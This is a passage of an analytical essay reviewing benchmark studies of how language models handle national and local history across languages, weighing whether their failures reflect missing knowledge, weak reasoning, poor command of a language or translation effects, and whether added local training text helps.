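The best models score so high on the Matura that they leave few failures to study. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses much harder questions. Its benchmark, ProHist-Bench, has 400 questions, all about the examinations China used to select its officials for some 1,300 years. Models have to explain terms, set out facts, build historical arguments and write essays in the style of a candidate of the time.

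For each question, historians listed the points that a good answer should include, 27 on average. Points that take more skill are worth more, and faults such as invented sources lose marks. A model's score is the percentage of available marks it earns after deductions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, marked the answers. On a sample of 50, its marks had a correlation of 0.77 with historians' marks.

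All 18 models did badly. On the first three kinds of task, Qwen3-235B scored highest, at 28, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest valid score, at under 3. Chinese models took most of the top places. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 27, was the only other model with a comparable score, while GPT-5.2 scored 14 with thinking on and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13. DeepSeek-R1 came second with itself as the grader, which is a reason to doubt its rank but hardly Qwen's.

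Models trained on a lot of Chinese text led, and there would be no obvious reason for this if reasoning were the main obstacle. Gao and colleagues think it shows how much specialised and culturally relevant training matters, though some of the lead may come from better Chinese, since the prompts were in that language. The top models passed 30 on the Tang, Song and Ming dynasties, but scores fell for the Liao and Jin, about which there is less text. Gao and colleagues describe this as a failure to transfer reasoning to poorly documented periods, but a simpler explanation is that the models know less about them.

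The detailed marks support the same conclusion. Qwen3-235B earned 38% of the points for reasoning from evidence but only 25% of those for organising facts, and 15 of the 18 models did better on reasoning. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a model can probably earn a point for argument with a well-phrased general sentence, while a point about a punishment or a date requires the exact name or year.

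Better evidence comes from the scores of around 20 historians, all professors or doctoral students, who averaged 29 without books, a little below the best models, and 61 with books. Books presumably do not make a historian better at reasoning, so much of the score must depend on having the facts at hand. The models were competitive on historical reasoning and essays, but on explaining terms and stating facts they fell far behind the historians who had books. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if the models' main weakness were reasoning.

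Some of the results do suggest trouble with reasoning. The average score fell from 21 on ordinary questions to 8 on those that Gao and colleagues had labelled hard because they involve several steps, several sources or a judgment. Some models also mixed up institutions from different dynasties, equating the metropolitan examination, a name that became standard under the Ming and Qing, with its rough counterpart under the Tang and Song. This error resembles the temporal disorientation in the Polish study and is just as ambiguous, because the models may not have learned when the name became standard.

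Thinking barely changed the scores of Gemini 3 Pro (26.71 to 26.73) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (18.77 to 18.72), though GPT-5.2 rose from 11 to 14. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in different fields, found no study that systematically compared historical reasoning with and without step-by-step thinking, and these three comparisons can't fill that gap. Even a large gain would not have shown that reasoning is what fails, because thinking also helps models recall facts.

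### Mathematics and history in Kazakh

Another way to separate reasoning from knowledge is to compare a model's results in different school subjects. A mathematics question in Kazakh requires some Kazakh and some reasoning but no knowledge of Kazakhstan. For *TUMLU*, Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues (2025) collected multiple-choice questions from schools and entrance exams in eight Turkic languages. They tested 12 models on up to 100 questions per subject, giving five solved examples before each question. The table shows percentage scores for five of the models.

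| Model | Mathematics, in Kazakh | History, in Kazakh | Mathematics, in Turkish | History, in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64 | 31 | 58 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 54 | 34 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75 | 52 | 61 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 57 | 40 | 70 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 77 | 63 | 94 |

In Kazakh, Qwen2.5 7B scored 33 points higher on mathematics than on history, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 22 points lower on mathematics than on history. With 100 questions in each subject, the margin of error on both differences is about 13 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Qwen's 31% on history is close to chance.

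Llama scored 23 points higher than Qwen on the same history questions, although it was far weaker at mathematics. The questions therefore can't have been impossible for a small model, and whatever reasoning ability helped Qwen with mathematics was not enough for it to match Llama. Qwen did score 69% on history in Turkish, where the questions imitate university entrance exams and Isbarov and colleagues consider them particularly difficult. Although Qwen might have been able to reason about mathematics but not history, a model that generally could not reason about history would be unlikely to score that high.

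Qwen's problem with Kazakh history more likely comes from missing knowledge or poor Kazakh than from weak historical reasoning. History questions use a wider vocabulary than equations, so a good mathematics score does not guarantee that Qwen understood the history questions. In Takase and Honda's estimates, languages outside the ten largest make up about 2% of the training text in both model families, so Kazakh's share may not explain the difference between the models. But Llama's 2% may have contained more Kazakh, or more history.

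The Kazakh mathematics questions cover only middle-school topics, which raises both models' scores and makes the subjects hard to compare directly. The history questions are all national in some languages but include world history in others, and Isbarov and colleagues do not specify which applies to Kazakh, so the table can't show a national-history gap. Neither problem affects the comparison between Llama and Qwen on history, because both models answered the same questions.

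Isbarov and colleagues also repeated the test with examples that explained each answer step by step. Qwen2.5 7B stayed at 31% on Kazakh history, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 54% to 46%. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gained an average of 2 points on history across four languages. Some of the losses may come from answers in a format the marking program could not read. Still, if models mainly needed to reason more carefully about history, these examples should probably have helped more.

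### Holding the reasoning constant

A clean test would pair each question about Poland with one that requires the same reasoning about a better-known country. The chronicle question could be paired with one using two passages about early kings of England, of the same length and with equally clear hints about who was ruling. Both questions would be in the same language, and the examiner would mark the choice of passage separately from the justification. CKE gives no mark to a candidate who chooses correctly but justifies the choice badly, so the official marks can't show which part went wrong.

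The researchers would also ask the model, in separate conversations, for each fact behind the two questions, such as the order in which the kings reigned. They could then compare only the pairs for which the model gave all of these facts correctly. If it still did worse on the Polish questions, the cause would be its reasoning about Poland. If the gap disappeared, the cause would be missing or poorly recalled facts.

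A third version of each question could concern an invented kingdom, with a list of its rulers and their dates printed above the passages. The kingdom could not have appeared in any model's training data, so the score would measure how well a model reads and orders sources when given all the facts. To detect a gap the size of Grok 4's, researchers would need about 110 questions of each kind, roughly twice as many as the three Matura papers contain.

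## Whether asking in another language brings out the answer

Translating a question does not change the fact or the reasoning needed to answer it. If a model answers correctly in only one of the two languages, it has therefore probably stored the fact. A model that fails in both may not have stored it.

Neither conclusion is certain. If a model guesses blindly on a four-option question asked in Lithuanian and in English, it will be right only in Lithuanian 19% of the time (¼ × ¾) and right only in English equally often, without having stored anything. So if a model is right only in Lithuanian much more often than only in English, something other than luck must be helping it in Lithuanian. A model that is wrong in both languages may still have stored the fact without being able to recall it.

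### Well-documented facts and local facts

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 220,000 four-option questions in 91 languages from 86 countries and pairs each with an English translation. Native speakers and regional organisations helped gather the questions, mainly from school, university and professional exams. About 78% of the material was previously unpublished, so models are less likely to have memorised it than the Lithuanian exams. History is the second-largest subject, with about 21,000 questions, but the main results combine all 29 subjects.

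The questions fall into four types. The historical examples here are illustrations and do not come from the test.

- Region-agnostic questions have the same answer everywhere, such as what radiocarbon dating measures.
- Region-conditional questions have different answers in different places. Most concern laws and institutions, but the type includes disputed events on which national curricula differ. Lithuanian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country in 1940, whereas Soviet schools taught that Lithuania joined voluntarily.
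- Region-anchored questions ask for a fixed, well-documented fact about a region, such as the year of the Union of Lublin between Poland and Lithuania (1569).
- Region-embedded questions also have a fixed answer, but one found mainly in local sources, as the names of the villagers tried after the attack at Kražiai probably are.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sorted the questions into these types and translated them. When two people sorted a sample of 100, they agreed on 76%, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them 80% of the time on average. Random sorting errors would make the types look more alike than they are. More seriously, GPT-5.5 may have labelled some facts as region-embedded because it did not recognise them. Since GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, that category would then include questions it was already likely to get wrong.

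The table shows percentage scores for the four commercial models and four of the open-weight ones, averaged over languages.

| Model | Region-anchored, original language | Region-anchored, English | Region-embedded, original language | Region-embedded, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 86.4 | 81.7 | 75.2 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 82.5 | 72.5 | 63.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.3 | 82.2 | 67.0 | 60.8 |
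| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.4 | 80.4 | 62.5 | 55.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.0 | 77.9 | 57.0 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.4 | 73.0 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 62.7 | 72.6 | 43.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.4 | 57.6 | 29.5 | 35.4 |

In the original languages, the commercial models scored on average 14.5 points lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones. By the guessing formula, that is a difference of about 19 points in knowledge. Some drop was expected, because a fact counts as region-embedded only if English sources rarely record it. The result therefore shows how much harder such facts are for models, but it is not independent evidence that their scarcity in English sources is the cause.

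In English, the same drop was 21 points. Asking in the original language raised the commercial models' scores by an average of 8.5 points on region-embedded questions and 2 points on region-anchored ones, so it helped them most where English sources are scarcest.

However, these models also did 2 points better in the original language on region-agnostic questions, where local knowledge should not matter. The most likely reason is that translation into English damaged some questions. It may have damaged region-embedded questions more, because they are full of local names and terms, so I would not attribute all 8.5 points to better recall.

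Most open-weight models did no better when asked in the original language. Llama 3.1 8B scored 19 points lower on region-anchored questions and 6 points lower on region-embedded ones. The gap between its two scores narrowed only because it did so much worse on the well-documented facts.

### Right in one language and wrong in the other

The overall scores don't show whether a model gets the same questions right in both languages. The next table shows this for all questions about a particular region (every type except region-agnostic). Its first and last columns are derived from the figures that Romanou and colleagues report.

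| Model | Right in both (%) | Right only in the original language (%) | Right only in English (%) | Wrong in both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65 | 14 | 4 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65 | 12 | 4 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61 | 12 | 7 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 12 | 8 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 12 | 8 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 13 | 15 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 | 13 | 24 | 43 |
| Blind guessing | 6 | 19 | 19 | 56 |

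The questions Gemini 3.5 Flash got right only in the original language outnumbered those it got right only in English by more than three to one, too large a gap to be due to chance. Romanou and colleagues tested the difference between the two languages separately for each combination of model and language. For the commercial models, the difference was statistically significant in 210 of 355 combinations, and 208 of those favoured the original language. For the open-weight models, it was significant in 855 of 1,800 combinations, and 674 of those favoured English.

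The small open-weight models in the Lithuanian exam study also did much better in English.

When a weak model answers a question correctly only in English, the cause is mostly its poor command of the other language. Of the regional questions that Llama 3.1 8B got right in English, it got 57.5% wrong in the original language. For region-agnostic questions, the figure was 54.2%. The two figures differed by less than 6 percentage points for every model tested. A model that gets so many science and mathematics questions wrong in another language will get history questions wrong too, even if it has learned the history.

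For the commercial models, the comparison between the second and last columns may matter more. GPT-5.5 missed 19% of the questions in both languages, and it must have guessed some others correctly without knowing the answers. Asking in the original language lets the models answer some questions they miss in English, but they still miss more of those questions than they get right.

### Weak language skills can hide an advantage

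A model may recall a fact about Nepal more easily in Nepali and still score lower in Nepali because it reads the language badly. The raw scores would then not show the benefit of asking in Nepali. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of recall and reading ability by testing 79 models in 13 languages besides English.

Each model answered two sets of questions in both English and the local language. One set had 2,058 culture-agnostic questions, which require no local knowledge. The other had about 6,000 culture-specific questions on subjects such as local history, law and customs, mostly from regional exams.

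The sets differ in difficulty, so subtracting one percentage from the other could mislead. A model that improves from 50% to 60% has not necessarily gained as much as one that improves from 85% to 95%. Zhang and colleagues therefore used an item response model, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question on one scale. A model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

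1/(1 + *e*<sup>−(θ − *b*)</sup>).

If ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. They gave each language model four abilities, one for each set of questions in each language, and assumed that translation leaves the difficulty of a question unchanged. They then calculated three gaps:

GlobalGap = θ<sub>agnostic, local</sub> − θ<sub>agnostic, English</sub>

LocalGap = θ<sub>specific, local</sub> − θ<sub>specific, English</sub>

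KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap

GlobalGap measures how much worse the model handles the local language in general. LocalGap combines that handicap with any advantage the local language gives in recalling local facts. Subtracting one from the other should isolate that advantage. The results, averaged over models, were as follows.

| Languages, from least to most digital text and data | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
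|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

For Telugu and Nepali, LocalGap minus GlobalGap is −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95. If a model answers 70% of questions correctly in English, switching to the local language lowers that to 41% for culture-agnostic questions (a GlobalGap of −1.22) but only to 64% for culture-specific ones (a LocalGap of −0.27). The model loses far less accuracy on local questions than its poor command of the language would suggest, although a user would still get more right answers in English.

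KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of model-language combinations and was larger for models from the region in question. For Chinese, it averaged 1.44 among models built in China and 0.74 among the others. LocalGap was positive in most languages for the four commercial models, which agrees with the INCLUDE-2.0 results.

The design probably inflates these figures. The culture-agnostic questions were translated from English into the local languages, while the culture-specific questions were translated into English. If translation always makes a question a little harder, it lowers GlobalGap and raises LocalGap, so KnowledgeGap grows by twice the effect of translation even if the models recall facts equally well in both languages. To produce the whole gap of 0.77 for the last group of languages, each translation would have to reduce a score of 70% to about 61%. That drop seems too large, especially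 as native speakers checked the English versions of the culture-specific questions and removed the poor ones. But memorisation also widens the gap, because models are most likely to have seen each question in its original language.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a model does worse in a local language, the cause is often poor command of the language rather than missing cultural knowledge. Their figures support this explanation of the difference between scores in the two languages, but they can't show how much knowledge the model lacks, because a missing fact lowers both scores. A model could know only a tenth of a country's history, recall it only in the local language, and still have a large positive KnowledgeGap.

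### Facts from a single edition of Wikipedia

Exam questions don't show in which language a model learned the answer. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, addressed this by choosing Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of twelve languages. One example is the identity of the German actor who usually dubs Brad Pitt, which is well known in Germany and of little interest elsewhere. They wrote 384 questions with a language model's help and translated each into the other eleven languages, with people checking the results. The models had to write out their answers, which almost eliminates lucky guesses.

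The best model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, answered about 64% of the questions correctly in the language of the article. It answered 42% correctly both in that language and in the language being tested, so for the other 22% it had stored the fact but could not produce it in another language. It missed a larger share, 36%, even in the language of the article, and the small open model OLMo 2 7B missed about 91%. Poor recall could explain some of these failures, but changing the language cannot bring out an answer that a model fails to give in the language of the source.

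Gemini 2.0 Flash recalled more when given hints. Its score rose from 34.5% to 41.4% when the question named the language of the article, and to 47.4% when it also gave the article's title. The model scored 94.3% when given the passage itself in the original language, so it could understand the questions and carry an answer from one language to another, but had difficulty recalling the facts from memory.

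Names explain some of that difficulty. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* reports a further experiment on these questions, in which the researchers began each model's thinking with the key name in its original language. Accuracy rose only slightly, by an average of 2.1 points when the two languages had different scripts and by 0.5 points when they shared one.

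A single wrong answer is also weak evidence that a model cannot recall a fact in a given language. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash when the Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti was founded. It correctly answered 1992 in Hindi. Its answers in other languages varied, but on average they matched the Hindi one. When the researchers took ten answers to every ECLeKTic question, the averages for different languages were practically indistinguishable for about 90% of questions. Combining several answers improved transfer between languages by up to 12 points. Tests that take one answer per language therefore overstate how many facts a model can recall in only one language.

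Newer models have made little progress on these questions. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) tested twenty models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. They measured how closely a model's success in other languages follows its success in the original language, on a scale where 1 is perfect transfer. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B answered more of the translated questions correctly than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B (25.4% against 18.0%), but both carried over about the same proportion of what they could answer in the original language, scoring about 0.82 for transfer.

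Bajpai and colleagues found that recent models transfer almost perfectly between languages on mathematics and on a test of general academic subjects, but they found no clear improvement over time on ECLeKTic. Transfer on ECLeKTic was also much weaker between languages with different scripts (0.62) than between languages with the same script (0.79), a difference that hardly existed in the other two tests. Local facts seem to be one of the few remaining areas where the language of the question still matters a great deal.

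Goldman and colleagues had to assume that a fact absent from, say, the Japanese Wikipedia is rare in Japanese text generally. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) avoids this assumption with a controlled experiment. The researchers removed the Persian text about certain people and things before training a model further, so that it could have learned facts about them only from English. The transfer score for questions in Persian was 39.9%, and the researchers conclude that some of the English knowledge was available in Persian but most was not.

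### Written answers and human translations

The advantage of the original language in INCLUDE-2.0 could come from machine translation or the multiple-choice format. Two smaller benchmarks test local facts with written answers and human translations.

For *MultiLoKo*, Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025) had native speakers write 500 questions for each of 31 languages, based on popular Wikipedia pages about local subjects. Their "mother tongue effect", the score in the local language minus the score in English, was 6.1 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 6.4 for Llama 3.1 405B and 3.1 for GPT-4o. Some weaker models did better in English.

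Of the questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash got right in at least one of the two languages, it got only 46% right in both. Together with its overall scores, this implies that it answered about 20% of all the questions correctly in both languages, 15% only in the local language, 8% or 9% only in English, and well over half in neither. These figures are rough, and Hupkes and Bogoychev accepted only answers that matched the expected wording. Even so, asking in a second language brings out few facts compared with the number that the model fails to give in either language.

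For *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) asked Czechs, Slovaks and Ukrainians to write questions about facts that are common knowledge at home but largely unknown abroad, and to translate them into English. Another language model marked the tested models' answers, and its marks agreed closely with human ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to the text-only questions.

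| Questions about | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia, in Czech | 83.1 | 78.0 | 60.0 | 29.6 |
| Czechia, in English | 80.7 | 75.8 | 63.1 | 36.5 |
| Slovakia, in Slovak | 73.3 | 64.2 | 47.7 | 19.6 |
| Slovakia, in English | 70.2 | 61.3 | 48.3 | 25.6 |
| Ukraine, in Ukrainian | 73.2 | 68.9 | 52.2 | 25.7 |
| Ukraine, in English | 72.2 | 63.0 | 54.9 | 34.1 |

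The strongest models again did better in the local language and the smaller ones in English. For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference was only 1 to 6 points, so part of the larger advantage on region-embedded questions in INCLUDE-2.0 may come from its translations. GPT-5 still missed about a quarter of the questions about Slovakia and Ukraine in either language, although each question was meant to be common knowledge in that country.

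Asking in a language other than English or the local one can greatly reduce accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered 58% of a second set of Czech questions when asked in Czech, 56% in English and 52% in Slovak, but only 30% in Ukrainian. It correctly answered 54% of the Ukrainian questions in both Ukrainian and English, but about 40% in Czech or Slovak. These results fit the finding that different scripts impede transfer. They also suggest that English is the best second language to try, perhaps because models are trained on so much English text.

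Both projects also measured how much machine translation matters. When Hupkes and Bogoychev replaced human translations with Google's, the three best models lost 4 to 6 points, about as much as they gained from the mother tongue effect. Libovický and colleagues had an annotator check translations between Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian, who judged 57% to 78% of Google Translate's to be perfect, compared with 82% to 98% of GPT-4o's. Google Translate had translated through English and garbled names in the process. A question about a battle or an official can become unanswerable if the translation changes one name, and a model's failure then looks like a gap in its knowledge.

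### Questions missed in both languages

To find facts that models lack altogether, Romanou and colleagues looked for region-anchored and region-embedded questions on which 23 models, taken together, did no better than chance in either language. These "knowledge-dark" questions made up 13.6% of the total. Among countries with at least 2,000 questions of these two types, the table shows the percentage for those with the most knowledge-dark questions.

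| Country | Questions | Missed in both languages (%) | Of which at chance (points) | Of which below chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 5,708 | 34.2 | 17.6 | 16.6 |
| Nigeria | 8,406 | 30.0 | 14.1 | 15.9 |
| Ethiopia | 2,013 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 16.1 |
| Paraguay | 2,897 | 17.4 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Iran | 7,175 | 16.8 | 10.5 | 6.3 |
| Kenya | 2,189 | 15.2 | 6.5 | 8.7 |

The label "knowledge-dark" is too strong for some of these questions. Chance level for 23 models is five or six right answers, so a question could qualify even if all four commercial models knew the answer, as long as almost none of the others got it right. Most of the 23 are open-weight models, and several are very small.

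Models that didn't know an answer and guessed would score near chance, so scores below chance suggest that the models favour the same wrong option. That option may be tempting, as "Polish" is in the question about the Third Statute, or the answer key may be wrong, in which case models that know the fact lose the point. The Qatari questions are suspect because the models missed 37.5% of the 259 in both languages, nearly always with scores below chance. Native speakers checked that the questions matched the original exams, but this would not catch a mistake in an exam's own key.

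For Ghana and Nigeria, models scored at chance on about half of the missed questions. These at-chance questions made up 17.6% of all questions about Ghana and 14.1% of those about Nigeria. Both shares are higher than the overall rate of missed questions, 13.6%, which counts all misses, whether at chance or not. These two countries are therefore the best evidence in the test that most models lack some regional facts.

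The models missed about twice as large a share of the questions about Ghana and Nigeria as of those about countries such as Iran and Paraguay, and language alone does not easily explain the difference. English is an official language in both Ghana and Nigeria, and their newspapers, courts and universities publish a great deal in it. If the models lacked facts only because people had recorded them in other languages, they should have done better on these two countries.

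The comparison would be more persuasive if the questions had originally been written in English. Romanou and colleagues used questions in six local languages for Ghana, including Twi and Ga, and in thirteen for Nigeria, from Hausa and Yoruba to Tyap and Tangale. More than 80% of the questions for each country concern regional facts, compared with 30% for Iran, so many probably come from exams on the language and customs of one community. English writing about Nigerian politics can be extensive without covering Tangale customs.

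The English translations are also least trustworthy for Tangale. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best model overall, scored 25% on the Tangale questions, which is exactly chance. GPT-5.5, which translated the questions, may not understand Tangale much better. If it mistranslated them, the English versions would be different questions, and the models would fail in both languages even when they knew the facts.

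Other evidence suggests that the country matters as well as the language. In HiST-LLM, where the expert history questions were all in English, models did worst on Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa. In INCLUDE-2.0, models scored on average 3.6 points higher in Chinese than in English on questions from mainland China, but 1.2 points lower on questions from Hong Kong, where English is an official language. English text may make up for a model's weakness in the local language if there is enough English text about the place, as there probably is for Hong Kong.

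Ghana and Nigeria seem to lack enough text about their local past in any language that models read well. Their school-leaving history exams would provide a better test because they are in English. Researchers could compare models' results on these exams with their results on British exams of similar difficulty, without translating any questions. If models still did much worse on the African exams, neither translation nor poor command of a local language could be the reason.

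## Whether supplying local text closes the gap

If models do badly on a country's history because their training data contains too little about it, more text about that country should help. Developers can add the text during training or include it in the prompt with the question. Either method would also help a model that has stored a fact but can't recall it, so an improvement does not prove that the fact was missing. But a large improvement would make it unlikely that weak historical reasoning is the main problem.

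### Bielik and the history of Poland

Dadas, Grębowiec and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Polish linguistic and cultural competency in large language models*, tested more than 30 models on 600 questions about Poland and its language, including 100 on Polish history from the tenth-century ruler Mieszko I to the present. About half of the 600 are closed questions, such as choosing from a list or matching two lists, and most of the others require a sentence containing a specific fact. A program checks each answer for the required words and gives no partial credit, so guessing helps less than on a four-option exam.

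One of the models was Bielik, which the Polish open-science project SpeakLeash and the computing centre Cyfronet built from Mistral 7B, a small model from the French company Mistral AI. They used continued pretraining, which means they trained the existing model further on new text, much of it Polish.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Polish history (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-v0.3 | 7 | 30 |
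| Bielik-0.1 | 7 | 58 |
| Bielik-2.3 | 11 | 76 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 12 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 8 | 25 |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 72 | 54 |
| Llama-3.1-405b | 405 | 73 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 84 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | not published | 91 |

Bielik-2.3 scored 46 points higher than Mistral-7b-v0.3, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Its 3-point lead over Llama-3.1-405b, which has 37 times as many parameters, could easily be due to chance.

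Bielik-2.3 differs from Mistral-7b-v0.3 in more than its Polish training text. According to *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2025), the developers started from version 0.2 of Mistral 7B and enlarged it from 32 layers to 50 by duplicating layers. They then trained it on 198 billion tokens, 90 billion of them from Polish documents. The rest included English text, to keep the model from forgetting what it already knew, and examples of instructions with good answers. After pretraining, they taught the model to follow instructions in Polish.

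Model size probably explains little of the difference in scores. Mistral-Nemo is slightly larger than Bielik-2.3 but scored only 28. Bielik-0.1 scored 28 points higher than Mistral-7b, which is the same size.

Instruction training is harder to rule out, because a model that answers briefly and in the required form will pass more of the program's checks. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) reports that continued pretraining on Macedonian text raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on a set of general tests from 47% to 52%, and that instruction training added another 2 points. None of those tests was about Macedonian history.

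Better evidence comes from *Bielik 11B v3* (Ociepa, Flis and colleagues, 2026), which reports INCLUDE scores for the Bielik models before instruction training. INCLUDE is the smaller forerunner of INCLUDE-2.0. On the Polish exam questions, Bielik v2 scored 53.5%, while Mistral 7B v0.2, the model it was built from, scored 37.2%. Averaged over 20 European languages, the difference was only 3 points. If the extra layers or the additional training had made the model better at exams in general, its scores in the other languages should have risen more. The comparison is still imperfect, since the developers had mixed some instructions into the pretraining text and INCLUDE covers many subjects besides history.

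Version 3 of Bielik, from January 2026, had about ten times as many Polish documents in its training mix as version 2. It scored 71.8% overall on the Polish benchmark, compared with 65.5% for the last version 2 model. Ociepa and colleagues do not break these totals down, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was in history. A gain of 6 points from ten times as many documents would fit the logarithmic relationship between text and recall described earlier.

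Version 3 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has 685 billion parameters, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.8%. Google has not said how much Polish text it uses, so Gemini's score doesn't show that a model can do this well without a lot of Polish text.

The Polish benchmark has no questions on world history, so it can show that Bielik knows more about Poland than Mistral does, but not whether the gap between national and world history has closed.

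### The same model with and without Basque text

*BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) compares language models' knowledge of the Basque Country with their general knowledge. It uses 4,756 trivia questions with three options each, split about evenly between the two. The questions come from Basque sources, and professional translators produced the English versions. Each half includes 300 questions on geography and history. One Basque question asks which king of Navarre died in 882, and one general question asks who went to prison in 1964 (Nelson Mandela).

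Etxaniz and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 2 with the same sizes of Latxa, which is Llama 2 after continued pretraining on Basque text. None of the models had instruction training. The table gives their scores on geography and history questions asked in English. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | Basque questions (%) | World questions (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.3 | 66.7 | 25.4 |
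| Latxa 7B | 43.7 | 55.3 | 11.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 43.3 | 76.0 | 32.7 |
| Latxa 13B | 53.3 | 72.0 | 18.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 54.3 | 82.3 | 28.0 |
| Latxa 70B | 58.0 | 74.0 | 16.0 |

Training on Basque text cut the gap roughly in half at every model size, but much of the narrowing came from models getting worse at questions about the rest of the world. The 7B model gained only 2 points on the Basque questions and lost 11 on the others, so its smaller gap mostly reflects forgetting. Only the 13B model's 10-point gain on Basque geography and history exceeds the margin of error of about 8 points, though the true margin is probably somewhat smaller because each pair of models answered the same questions.

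Across all eight subjects, the benefit is larger and too consistent to be luck. In order of model size, from smallest to largest, scores rose by 6, 13 and 13 points on Basque questions and fell by 11, 3 and 4 points on world questions. The 70B model improved most on Basque language and literature, from 46% to 76%, but gained only 4 points on geography and history. The largest part of Latxa's corpus is news, which probably mentions living writers far more often than ninth-century kings.

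These gains must have come from the models learning Basque facts from the new text or getting better at recalling facts they had already stored. Better reading can't explain them, because the new text was in Basque and the questions were in English, which Llama 2 already read well. Most of this knowledge carried over into English. Latxa 70B scored 63% on questions about Basque topics in English and 65% on the same questions in Basque. Transfer between languages was much weaker in earlier tests, perhaps because many of them required written answers, whereas here a model only had to recognise the right option.

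The two larger models gained 23 points on Basque geography and history when the questions were in Basque, compared with 10 and 4 points when they were in English. Llama 2 had been close to chance in Basque, so much of the improvement in that language must come from understanding the questions. The same is probably true, to a lesser extent, of Bielik's 46 points, because Dadas and colleagues asked their questions in Polish. But Bielik-0.1 scored 28 points higher than Mistral-7b on history and only 2 points higher on Polish grammar, so a better command of Polish is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

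Results from other languages are mostly positive, though training on local text does not always help. Takase and Honda compared Llama 3.1 8B with Swallow, a version with continued pretraining in Japanese. On three sets of questions about Japan, the scores rose from 31% to 58%, from 28% to 66% and from 72% to 86%. The two also found that such gains are in line with the computation spent on the new language. But a 32-billion-parameter model that another team had adapted from Qwen2.5 in the same way lost 3 points on one set, gained 3 on another and hardly changed on the third.

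Zhang and colleagues compared five models that developers had adapted to a single language with general models. They measured each model's KnowledgeGap, which is how much more easily it recalls local facts in the local language than in English. The gap was larger for the Greek and Polish models and slightly smaller for the Persian and Arabic ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adaptation added cultural knowledge in Greek and Polish but mainly improved the command of the language in Persian and Arabic. This may be too pessimistic about Persian and Arabic, because a model's KnowledgeGap would not grow if it learned new facts in Persian and could also give them in English, as Latxa could with Basque facts.

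### The kind of text matters

Latxa's small gain on history could mean that developers have been adding the wrong local text. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) tested this for Portuguese by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 7B in two ways. They trained Curió 7B on 100 billion tokens of Portuguese web text. They trained Curió-Edu 7B for two passes on only the pages that a classifier had rated as educational or scientific, which came to 10 billion tokens.

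The smaller selection worked better. On tasks about Brazil, scored so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, Curió-Edu reached 40.3 and Curió 36.3. Curió had scored 33.1 after 20 billion tokens of unselected text. Training on five times as much ordinary web text added about 3 points, while choosing better pages added about 7 without any extra training. On general knowledge, the additional web text lowered Curió's score from 40.8 to 37.6, while Curió-Edu scored 46.5.

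Almeida and colleagues do not report a score for history, and the tasks about Brazil are only a rough substitute. Educational pages contain many exercises, so the result still fits the earlier finding that models recall facts better after training on questions and answers than on plain repetition. The classifier also removed a lot of low-quality text, which could explain the improvement just as well. Selection mattered less for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which gained less than 2 points on the tasks about Brazil and did worse on most other subjects.

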